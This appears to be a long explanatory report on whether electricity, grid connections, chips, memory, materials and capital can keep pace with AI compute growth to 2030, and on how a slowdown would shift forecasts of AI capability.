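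Efficiency gains have nearly offset rising demand before. Eric Masanet and colleagues reported in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020) that computing work in data centres rose about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose only 6%. Companies moved work from half-empty server rooms to large, well-run sites, and much of the gain from that move is no longer available. The IEA's scenarios for 2035 suggest that demand now matters more. Faster efficiency gains lower data-centre electricity use by a little over 15%, while faster adoption, with fewer supply problems, raises it by about 45%.

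If the supply of power were fixed, the rebound would be complete. Developers would use every gain in operations per joule to perform more operations, and their electricity use would stay at the limit.

### How far chips can improve

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information must produce heat. Erasing a bit leaves it in the same state whether it started as a 0 or a 1, so the difference between the two has to pass into the surroundings. The minimum heat is

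*kT* ln 2 ≈ 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules

at a room temperature of 300 kelvin, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. Running the computer colder lowers this figure, but even a perfect refrigerator would use up the saving.

The training run in the example spends about 3 × 10^−12 joules on each operation, which is Landauer's minimum for erasing a billion bits. Even if each operation erased ten thousand bits, the run would use 100,000 times the minimum. The minimum applies only to erasure, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle avoid erasing anything by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. Such *reversible* computers would have to work slowly to save energy, and nobody has built one that could compete with an ordinary AI chip.

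CMOS chips, which include almost all present chips, will reach a practical limit much sooner. Their transistors need enough energy to keep random heat from flipping them, their wires have to be charged each time a signal changes, and some current leaks even when the chip is idle. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the minimum energy for each and concluded that such chips could reach about 5 × 10^15 operations per joule on very short, four-bit numbers. That would be roughly 200 times as efficient as the chips of the time, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000.

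At 33% a year, a 200-fold improvement would take about 19 years. At the low end of the range, chips would reach the limit after 14 years, and progress would probably slow before then. The limit applies to one technology, but developers could run into power shortages long before they reach it. If they kept quadrupling their compute every year without using more power or extending their runs, they would exhaust a 200-fold gain in less than four years.

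### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which proves that physics allows general intelligence at very low power. To compare it with a chip, someone has to convert the activity of neurons into operations. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough, though he considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. On his central figure, the brain manages

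10^15 ÷ 20 = 5 × 10^13

operations per joule, about 170 times as many as the training run. Over his full range, the brain's advantage could be as small as a factor of two or as large as 17,000.

The difference is larger for learning. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years, and the example training run uses 130,000 times as much. But evolution shaped the brain's structure over hundreds of millions of years, so a person doesn't start learning from nothing. A company can also copy a trained model to any number of machines and divide the training energy among all its users, whereas every person has to learn separately.

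The brain also needs a body, which uses about 100 watts of food energy. At ten calories of fossil fuel per calorie of food, the American food system, from farm to kitchen, uses roughly a kilowatt of fuel to feed one person. An H100 averages about the same power during training, including its share of the site's power use.

The brain also doesn't give engineers a design to copy. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, tolerate many errors and store memories in the same connections that process signals. AI chips switch billions of times a second and spend much of their energy moving data to and from separate memory. Researchers have built chips that imitate some of the brain's features, but none has replaced ordinary AI chips for training large models.

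## Whether power, chips and materials can be supplied fast enough to 2030

Contractors can build a data centre in a year or two, but the turbines, power lines and chip factories it depends on take longer to expand. Even a cheap part can delay a site. Batteries, transformers and circuit breakers account for under 10% of the cost of building a data centre, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited in Dir.bg's *Почти половината нови центрове за данни в САЩ са пред отлагане* (2026), but no site can open without them.

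### How long each link takes

| Link | Time in the United States |
|---|---|
| Data centre building | 1 to 2 years |
| Environmental impact statement, where the law requires one | more than 2 years |
| Large transformer | 2 to 4 years |
| Gas turbine | 3 to 7 years |
| New transmission lines | 5 to 10 years |
| Grid connection in the most crowded areas | 7 to 10 years |

The consultancy Deloitte estimated the times for buildings and environmental reviews, as reported in Quartz's *AI data centers could need 30 times more power by 2035*. The transformer range and the longest turbine wait come from *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, on the economics blog Knowledge Problem. The transmission estimate comes from another consultancy, Wood Mackenzie, and is reported in ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb*. The connection times and the shorter turbine wait come from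 *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026). They work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data-centre forecast.

These steps overlap, so the slowest one sets the opening date. Suppose a developer starts everything in January 2027, and the building takes 18 months, the transformer three years and the grid connection seven years. The building is ready in mid-2028 but has no power until 2034. If the developer instead powers the site with turbines that take four years to arrive, it can open in 2031.

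Large companies do better than this because they order transformers and switchgear before they finish planning a site. Buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10–15% in advance to hold a place in the queue, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. This gets the richest buyers served first, but it adds equipment only if manufacturers expand their factories, which takes two to three years. In September 2025, Hitachi Energy announced a plant in Virginia that it expects to open in 2028. Turbine makers have particular reason to be cautious about expanding, because they did so for a boom in American gas plants around 2000 and orders then collapsed.

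Wood Mackenzie calculates that the United States needs 16.4 GW of new gas plants a year until 2035. The country added 4 GW a year between 2023 and 2025. In Texas, electricity sells for $30–40 per MWh, but investors would need $78–100 per MWh to build a new gas plant. Data centres could afford that, but households would also pay the higher market price.

PJM, the grid that stretches from Virginia to Chicago, is the most exposed. ITPro reports that it has 78 GW of committed data-centre demand and only 36 GW of dependable new generation on the way. BloombergNEF, a research firm, expects much less demand, 31 GW of data centres by 2030, according to ITPro's *US data center power demand forecast to hit 106GW by 2035*. That would still exceed the 28.7 GW of generation BloombergNEF expects PJM to gain. Straight Arrow News' *Data centers projected to need double California's current power by 2035*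 reports that PJM's independent market monitor has told federal regulators that PJM plans to connect data centres it cannot serve reliably.

Until 2030, most of the extra electricity will probably come from existing plants. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) finds that faster data-centre growth leads to hardly any additional capacity by then, so existing gas and coal plants run for more hours and cover 55–85% of the extra demand. They have room to do this for most of the year, since American power plants produced an average of 477 GW in 2023 from a capacity of about 1,200 GW. The shortage is therefore worst on the hottest and coldest days, and in places where the power lines are already full.

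### Nineteen per cent against two

The most quoted comparison of 2026, from the insurance broker Howden, is that the power going to American data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2% a year (Arshad, 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*, Fortune). TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* mistakes this ratio of growth rates for a ratio of demand to supply. If demand were ten times supply, nine out of ten data centres would have no electricity.

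The comparison is less alarming in absolute terms, because data centres started from almost nothing. They took about 0.1% of grid capacity in 2000 and about 5% in 2025. For every 100 GW of grid capacity, 19% growth in data centres now adds

5 × 0.19 ≈ 1 GW

of demand a year, and 2% growth in the grid adds 2 GW of supply. The grid therefore still adds about twice what data centres take. If both rates continued, data centres would reach 10.5% of capacity in just under five years, and from then on their growth alone would exceed the growth of the whole grid. That could be too optimistic, because much of the new capacity is solar, which produces far less over a year than a gas plant of the same size.

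Howden also estimates that to keep their share of grid capacity at 5%, data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 GW, from outside the grid by 2030. This implies a total demand of about 190 GW, far above Smith and colleagues' main 2030 forecast of 649 TWh, which averages 74 GW, even with generous room for peaks. Howden considers the 58% unlikely. It also sells insurance to companies that build their own power plants. Lisay (2026), in *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold*, adds that power constraints can lengthen a construction schedule by up to 72 months, which fits the longest connection queues but not the typical project.

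### How many projects are late

Sightline Climate (2026), a research company, predicted that 30–50% of the large data-centre capacity due to open worldwide in 2026 would not open by the end of the year. It counted about 140 projects with a combined capacity of 16 GW, of which about 5 GW was under construction and the other 11 GW had only been announced. Many news sites overstated this prediction in the spring of 2026, reporting that half of the data centres planned for the United States that year faced delay or cancellation.

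On 1 April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data for the United States alone, where companies had announced about 12 GW and were building only about a third of it. Other outlets then mixed the US and worldwide figures. For example, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) applied the worldwide percentage to the United States and raised the 11 GW to 16 GW.

Even in Sightline's worst case, 2026 would be a record year. If half of the 16 GW opened on time, the total would be 8 GW, compared with nearly 6 GW in 2025, the previous record, as Axios reported in *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). A Sightline analyst told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat the 2025 record.

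Knuhtsen and colleagues think the count is wrong. They say satellite images show that the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction. In the six months to June, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centres that large cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those they rent. They publish little of the underlying data, but an outside figure supports their view. Grid power supplied to American data centres rose by 25% in 2025 to 64.4 GW, according to S&P Global (2026). That increase of about 13 GW is more than twice Sightline's figure for the whole world, though it also includes smaller sites and cryptocurrency mines.

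Several other estimates are also near one half, but they measure different things. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will eventually build half of the proposals larger than 100 megawatts. A manager at the insurance broker Marsh told Fortune that 50–60% of projects would miss their one-to-two-year schedules. The bank Goldman Sachs thinks half of planned capacity may materialise in the near term. Such figures count both a speculative project that nobody ever builds and a financed one that opens six months late as trouble, but only the second takes away computing power that a company was relying on.

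Texas has the largest collection of speculative projects. By April 2026 its grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, mostly from data centres, although the state's record demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 GW of this as "phantom" demand. A state law now requires applicants to show that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept power cuts in emergencies, and speculative requests have started to slow. Fortune (2026) reports that in June Governor Greg Abbott, citing affordability, also asked the grid operator to impose operating limits on data centres.

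### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, Oracle's planned campus in southern New Mexico, is a better example of a serious delay because it had money, a customer and a site. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed its history from state and federal filings.

The developers planned two gas power plants on the site. They asked for permits limiting each plant to just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026, Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and proposed fuel cells instead, which emit much less but need the same gas.

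The gas was to arrive through a single new pipeline carrying 400,000 dekatherms a day, enough for about 2.4 GW of electricity at 50% efficiency. In March, New Mexico refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In May, federal regulators opened a full review, so the pipeline could not start in August as the contract required. In June, Oracle still told investors that it would deliver in the first half of 2027, although SemiAnalysis had by then moved its forecast to 2029.

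In September, Oracle sent the developers a *force majeure* notice, which invokes a contract clause for events outside a company's control. The Week's *Data centers* explains that Oracle wanted to protect itself financially in case the project was late or never finished. Liu (2026) writes in *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, that Oracle will postpone its payments if the site is not running in 2028.

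Project Jupiter ran into problems with permits, land rights and dependence on a single supply route. Gas depletion was not an obstacle, because New Mexico is one of the largest gas producers in the United States.

### Votes against data centres

Local opposition, which slowed Project Jupiter at every stage, has spread. Arshad reports that on 3 November 2026, voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A University of Pennsylvania survey that summer found that 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area. Wilden (2026) reports in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* that the analytics firm Orennia estimated 191 GW of planned capacity was newly at risk after the elections, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

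Most of those 191 GW would probably never have opened anyway. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that bans mainly affect places where nobody is building. For example, developers had planned less than 5 megawatts in Maine, where the governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban. That argument is weaker after November, because opponents now have many victories to cite in counties where developers do want to build.

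Part of the dispute is about infrastructure costs, which AI companies could afford to cover. A Cornell University study in *Nature Energy* found that data centres paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused on four grids in 2025. Paying the rest would have cost them another $5.1 billion. Citigroup expects large technology companies to spend more than $2.8 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2029, so making them pay the full amount would barely slow construction. Money is less likely to satisfy residents who object to noise, water use or the buildings themselves.

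### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024), written before most of these delays, examines whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. It estimates the largest run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030.

| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, across several American sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
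| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The *latency* limit exists because training proceeds in steps, and each step can start only after the previous one finishes. More chips can process more data within a step, but beyond a certain amount the extra data improves the model little, so a bigger model needs more steps and more time.

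Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. Such a run would need about 6 GW. To estimate what would be available, Epoch AI assumed that American data centres would grow by 15% a year to 90 GW and that ordinary computing would take 60 GW. If one company held a third of the remaining 30 GW and devoted 80% of that to a single run, it would have

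30 × 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 8 GW.

Power has so far grown faster than the 2024 study assumed. American data centres drew 25% more from the grid in 2025, while the study assumed 15%. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts AI capacity worldwide at about 30 GW by the end of that year, which is what the study expected in the United States alone in 2030. The newer figure counts every AI chip sold, including those not yet installed in a data centre, and multiplies their power rating by 2.5 to allow for servers and cooling. But if three-quarters of the chips were in the United States, the country already had over 20 GW, with five years left to reach 30.

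*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, an Epoch AI newsletter from December 2025, argues that electricity is a small enough part of a data centre's cost for companies to pay extra to get it sooner. For a one-gigawatt site, paying $210 per MWh instead of $70 would add about $1.2 billion a year. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, says that each quarter of delay at such a site costs about $10 billion in revenue. Huang has a reason to exaggerate, since he sells the chips used in these sites, but even at a tenth of his figure, opening two years earlier would bring in $8 billion, enough to cover the extra cost of power for more than six years.

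Buyers cannot get more turbines by paying more when factories have no time to build them, but solar panels and batteries are easier to get. At the prices given earlier, a solar and battery plant supplying one steady gigawatt in a very sunny place costs about $6.4 billion, compared with about $47 billion for a gigawatt of AI computing at the price of xAI's cluster. But the plant would cover 200 to 300 square kilometres, and five such plants would need 30 GW of panels, well over half of what the United States installs in a year.

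### Making power on site

Many data centre developers no longer wait for a grid connection. ITPro reports that US data centres plan more than 90 GW of on-site generation, and Arshad notes that some states now require it. Because large turbines are scarce, companies also use small turbines, piston engines, fuel cells and old aircraft engines. Liu cites a New York Times report that xAI has installed eight converted aircraft engines in Mississippi. An analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy told Xinhua that such engines let a data centre open within two years, and that buyers care more about speed than cost or efficiency.

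On-site power needs more equipment than a grid connection because the site must provide its own backup. Suppose a site needs ten turbines running, and each works 95% of the time and breaks down independently of the others. If the site has exactly ten, they all work at once only 60% of the time. It needs 13 to have enough power 99.7% of the time. A grid shares its spare plants among millions of users, so it needs proportionally fewer. Moving data centres off the grid therefore makes the turbine shortage worse.

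AI computing also strains generators. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results, so a site's power use can jump or drop almost instantly. Wood Mackenzie warns that these swings can damage turbines and engines, and that the batteries used to smooth them have short lives. Malik (2026) reports in *AI’s Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* that the swings are already wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems.

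Morgan Stanley estimates that American data centres will need 97 GW by 2028 and that supply will fall 70 GW short. On-site gas, fuel cells and nuclear power would reduce the shortfall to 33 GW. If that forecast is right, self-supply would close just over half of the gap but still leave about a third of the demand without power on time. New fission and fusion plants will contribute little before 2030, since hardly any could be finished by then.

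### Flexible demand, several sites and other countries

A data centre that can reduce its power use for a few hours a year puts much less strain on the grid. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that existing American power plants could support 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their electricity each year, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%. On Huang's figures, a one-gigawatt site would lose about $100 million a year by giving up 0.25%, far less than it would lose by waiting another three months for a grid connection.

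The Duke study examined whether there are enough power plants, not whether the lines can carry the electricity, so flexible demand cannot help where a local line is full. Developers can pause a training run more easily than a service people are using, and those services are often busy on the hottest afternoons. Wood Mackenzie says grid operators regard flexible connections as a stopgap and still intend to build new transmission.

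Developers can also divide a training run among several sites, so that no single grid has to supply it all. Epoch AI estimated that links carrying 4 to 20 petabits a second between data centres would support runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 operations, and that existing data centres were on course to have such links. A developer could then use ten 500 MW connections where no single 5 GW connection is available. Splitting a run doesn't add to the electricity supply, and each site still has to wait in a queue for its grid connection.

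Building abroad gives access to other grids. In *The data center construction boom*, the insurer Allianz Commercial expects data center capacity in Asia and the Pacific, excluding China, to grow from about 9 GW to more than 28 GW by 2030. That would help, but an increase of about 19 GW over several years and many countries is not much more than the United States added in 2025.

Other countries also face limits. Data centres use about 21% of Ireland's electricity, and the grid operator there has in effect refused new ones since 2022, according to RMI's *Fast, Flexible Solutions for Data Centers*. Google stopped work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review. The Gulf states have cheap energy and plenty of land, but drones attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026, according to Adnkronos' *Data center e AI esposti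 a rischi crescenti*.

### Data centres in orbit

Solar panels in a suitable orbit receive nearly constant sunlight and need no grid connection or planning permission. Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?* gives an estimate that a 5 GW data centre would need a solar array measuring 4 by 4 kilometres. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre, so an array of that size would receive about 22 GW and produce about 5 GW if its panels were 23% efficient.

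Cooling is harder in space than on Earth, though supporters often mention the cold of space as a second advantage. No air or water carries the heat away, so the station has to radiate it. A flat radiator at 27°C gives off at most about 0.9 kilowatts per square metre from its two sides, so 5 GW of computing would need at least 5.5 square kilometres of radiators. Hotter radiators could be smaller, if the chips could tolerate the higher temperature.

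Weight is a bigger obstacle in the short term. Current AI servers weigh about 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which comes to 50,000 tonnes for 5 GW before adding panels or radiators. All the world's rockets put a few thousand tonnes into orbit each year. Designers could make the servers much lighter, but repairs would remain difficult. Google, which plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027, calculated that for orbital computing to compete on cost, launch prices would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram, which might happen by the mid-2030s. A few demonstrations are likely by 2030, but they will not relieve the power shortage.

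### Chips and memory

Prices suggest that power and chips are both in short supply, although Liu and Live Science both say electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on AI. If a shortage of power for data centres were the only problem, unused chips and memory would pile up and become cheaper. Instead, memory costs rose roughly fivefold and storage costs threefold between early 2025 and spring 2026, according to an analyst at the research firm Omdia in TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*.

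AI chips depend on two processes that few companies have mastered. *High-bandwidth memory* consists of stacked memory chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. *Advanced packaging* joins these stacks to the processor closely enough for data to move quickly between them. TSMC of Taiwan does most of this packaging and also makes most of the processors.

High-bandwidth memory takes up about three times as much silicon as the same amount of ordinary memory, according to Micron. If manufacturers move 20% of their production to it, the supply of ordinary memory falls by 20%, but the supply of high-bandwidth memory rises by only about a third of the amount lost. This is why AI has made phones and laptops more expensive. A new memory factory takes several years to build. Micron began one in Idaho in 2023 and expects its first output in 2027.

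Packaging has been quicker to expand because it uses less demanding equipment. TSMC roughly doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and set out to do so again in 2025. Processor production is harder to expand because it needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest features on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it sells around 50 a year. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024.

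In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers could supply the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips for a single training run by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Even the low end would allow a run of 10^29 operations, 5,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Limited chip supply could therefore halve the largest run of 2030 compared with Epoch AI's central forecast without stopping growth.

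Chips could also arrive before there is enough power to run them. The Week quotes the Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant's warning that AI companies may end up with "too many chips and not enough operable server farms". A chip that sits idle for two years for lack of electricity loses much of its value, because newer chips are by then much more efficient.

### The United States and China

China does not share the United States' power shortage. Its generating capacity reached about 3,900 GW at the end of 2025, over 500 GW more than a year earlier. The United States has about 1,300 GW and added roughly 50 GW in the same year. Most of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum output, but China is still building much faster. It also builds long-distance transmission lines much faster, partly because landowners and local governments are less able to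 block them.

China is short of AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and ASML has never been allowed to sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines there. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the large AI systems surveyed and China about 15%, though the survey probably covered only 10–20% of the world total.

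Plentiful electricity can make up for inefficient chips if there are enough of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 of its own processors and performs about 1.7 times as many calculations as a comparable Nvidia system with 72, but uses about four times as much power. Each operation therefore takes about 2.3 times as much energy. To match 30 GW of American computing, China would need about 70 GW. The generating capacity it adds in a single year can supply more than the extra 40 GW on average. However, China could not build that many chips, so its spare electricity does not help until its factories can make enough.

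Policy can change the balance between America and China faster than construction can. In December 2025, the American government said it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. If China could buy as many advanced chips as it wanted, it could probably power them sooner than American companies could.

### Copper, water and restricted minerals

Copper is a smaller problem for data centres than for the replacement of fossil fuels. A common estimate is that data centres need 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt. At that rate, building 20 GW a year would take 540,000 tonnes annually, or a little over 2% of world mine production. New power lines would add to that. A copper shortage would affect data centres mainly by raising the prices of transformers and cable.

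American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, according to Smart Water Magazine. US public water systems supply about 39 billion gallons a day, so they deliver that amount in about ten and a half hours. In dry places, though, one large site can strain a town's supply. Sealed cooling systems use very little water but more electricity, which makes the power shortage slightly worse.

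China refines nearly all of the world's gallium, used in power electronics, and most of its germanium, used in optical fibre. It banned exports of both to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. Neither element is rare. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining, and several countries produced it until Chinese competition made it unprofitable. Restarting that production would take years, so a new ban could cause a serious shortage in the late 2020s, though probably not a permanent one.

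### What could outlast 2030

Turbines, transformers, memory and chip packaging are bottlenecks. Manufacturers are building factories to relieve them, many of which are due to open between 2027 and 2029. Waiting times will also depend on demand. If AI companies double their orders every year, a factory that doubles its output in three years will still have a waiting list in 2030.

The shortage of transmission lines will last longer. A line that takes ten years and starts in 2026 will open in 2036, and extra spending in 2029 couldn't get it ready by 2030. Local opposition could weaken or grow at any time. Both limits apply to particular places, so they are more likely to move data centres to Texas deserts, other countries or sites with private gas plants than to prevent them. China's lack of advanced lithography machines could also last into the 2030s, because it would have to develop an industry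 that took ASML and its suppliers decades to build.

Capital may become the hardest limit to overcome. A Brookings study projects $10.3 trillion of American investment in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, an average of $1.3 trillion a year, or about 4% of current US GDP. Investors might finance that if AI earns enough. But if spending doubled every year from $1.3 trillion, it would exceed US GDP in less than five years. Growth in AI spending therefore has to slow to roughly the growth rate of the revenue that supports it, even if every site gets its power on time.

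## What a slowdown in computing growth would do to AI forecasts

Growth in AI computing has to slow eventually, whether power, chips or money runs short first. How much this changes a forecast depends on how the forecaster treats compute. Some forecasters extend the past trend in AI performance without modeling compute. Others model compute and research effort and derive performance from them.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, makes a simple trend forecast in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). OpenAI's model o1, released in December 2024, had a 50% time horizon of 39 minutes, and horizons had been doubling every 218 days. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, was eight doublings away, so models would reach it 4.8 years after o1, in late 2029. Horizons now double every four months, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*.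 At that pace, eight doublings take 32 months, and models would reach a one-month horizon in the second half of 2027.

Compute grew several-fold a year throughout the period this trend covers, so anyone who extends the trend is assuming that compute will keep growing that fast. In its paper, METR expects limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

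### Progress with flat power

Suppose that AI companies never get more electricity than they have now. Engineers still make chips 1.4 times as efficient each year, companies replace their old chips, and researchers' methods still become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by

1.4 × 3 ≈ 4.2 times a year,

compared with 4 × 3 = 12 times if compute keeps quadrupling. After five years it would be about 1,300 times as large as today, instead of 250,000 times. Each year of progress at the old rate would take ln 12 ÷ ln 4.2, or about 1.7 years.

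The threefold gain is uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's standard fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, cite an estimate of a factor of six a year for modern models. With flat power, these figures give growth of 3.5 to 8.4 times a year.

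More importantly, methods could also improve more slowly, because researchers need compute to test new ones. Methods have been improving threefold a year while compute grew fourfold, and 3 is about 4^0.79. If the same relationship held when compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, methods would improve by a factor of 1.4^0.79, or about 1.3, each year.

| Case | Compute, per year | Methods, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time to make five years' progress at the old rate |
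|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps quadrupling | 4× | 3× | 12× | 5 years |
| Flat power, methods unaffected | 1.4× | 3× | 4.2× | 9 years |
| Flat power, methods slow with compute | 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.8× | 21 years |

The same power limit therefore causes a delay of four years or sixteen, depending on how far algorithmic progress relies on compute.

Today's models would keep getting cheaper to run even if computing growth slowed. Genewein and colleagues, all but one of them at Google DeepMind, estimate that if companies stopped increasing their investment in computing, better hardware and methods would still cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task by a factor of at least four each year. At a factor of four, a task that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. AI could therefore spread into far more work even if the best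 AI stopped improving.

### Forecasts that build in a limit

In his 80,000 Hours article, Benjamin Todd argues that AI will either reach AGI by around 2030 or start to improve much more slowly. Continued progress requires exponential growth in investment and the research workforce, and he expects bottlenecks around 2030. He thinks the drivers of progress will last until at least 2028, and he puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%.

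A slowdown would spread the remaining chance of AGI over more years without removing it. Suppose that every twelvefold increase in effective compute brings a 10% chance of AGI. While compute quadruples each year and better methods supply the rest of that increase, the chance is 10% a year. If power use stops growing, the chance falls to about 6% a year if methods keep improving at the same rate, and to 2.5% if their progress slows along with compute growth.

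Todd also describes a limit, separate from electricity, on how fast companies can expand *reinforcement learning*. In this method, which they use to train reasoning models, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In 2024 reinforcement learning took a tiny fraction of training compute, so companies could increase it enormously without adding much to the total. It now takes more than half, so it can grow only about as fast as the total.

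The philosopher Toby Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027. He has argued that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently, and that companies have already made the cheap increases. So far, forecasts of slow returns have been inaccurate in mathematics. Todd predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models had nearly solved it by September 2026. Mathematics is a favourable case for AI, though, because a computer can check the answers.

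Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* bases its forecast on investors' uncertainty about what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn. Because of this uncertainty, they increase compute in steps and wait to see the revenue from each. Larger steps take longer, by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in investment. Renting $30 million worth of chips takes almost no time, a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a $300 billion investment may need new chip factories, which take four to five years.

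Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but longer lead times would push the date to about 2035. Going from $15 billion to a trillion dollars takes less than two tenfold increases, so the five-year delay depends on how delays accumulate from one increase to the next. Epoch AI acknowledges that the true effect could be half as large, since companies can apply for permits early or build unusually fast, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

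A slowdown could also affect AI later than it affects construction. Epoch AI thought companies could keep making their training runs five times as large each year for another year or two by taking compute from other uses. A forecaster who watched only the largest models would therefore miss the start of the slowdown.

### Time horizons under slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate the delay to particular abilities. Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and researchers improve algorithms only by running experiments, so a larger staff makes no difference without more compute. New ideas may also get harder to find. After a short adjustment, algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute, which gives

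future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth).

If the growth of compute halves, the growth of time horizons halves too. Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so a fall from fourfold to twofold a year halves the growth rate.

OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025 have compute growth slowing from about 2028. Under those projections, the forecast date for a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability moves from 2029, where the current trend would put it, to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

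As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods. Horizons rose with compute roughly as predicted, but levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. If that flattening is real, the predicted delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

This check tests the link between compute and horizons, but provides little evidence on whether algorithms depend on compute. The main evidence that they do is that compute and horizons both grew steadily between 2018 and 2025, but so did the number of researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added OpenAI's staff to the model and let staff numbers keep growing, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%. Their model would fail if AI could do the research and so supply far more labour than any company could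 hire. They state that the model assumes this won't happen.

The predicted dates are also outdated. Whitfill and colleagues started from a seven-month doubling time, and OpenAI's spending on compute is now growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI. The calculation is more useful for showing how long a given slowdown would delay a milestone than for predicting when AI will reach it.

### Forecasts of what is technically feasible

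The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, simulates compute and research labour together. Its forecasts are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, so an overall prediction must also account for how likely that is.

For example, suppose a forecast gives a 60% chance of some ability by 2030 if only technology sets the pace. If there is a 40% chance that power shortages, regulation or a voluntary pause will lower this to 25%, the overall probability is

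0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 25% = 46%.

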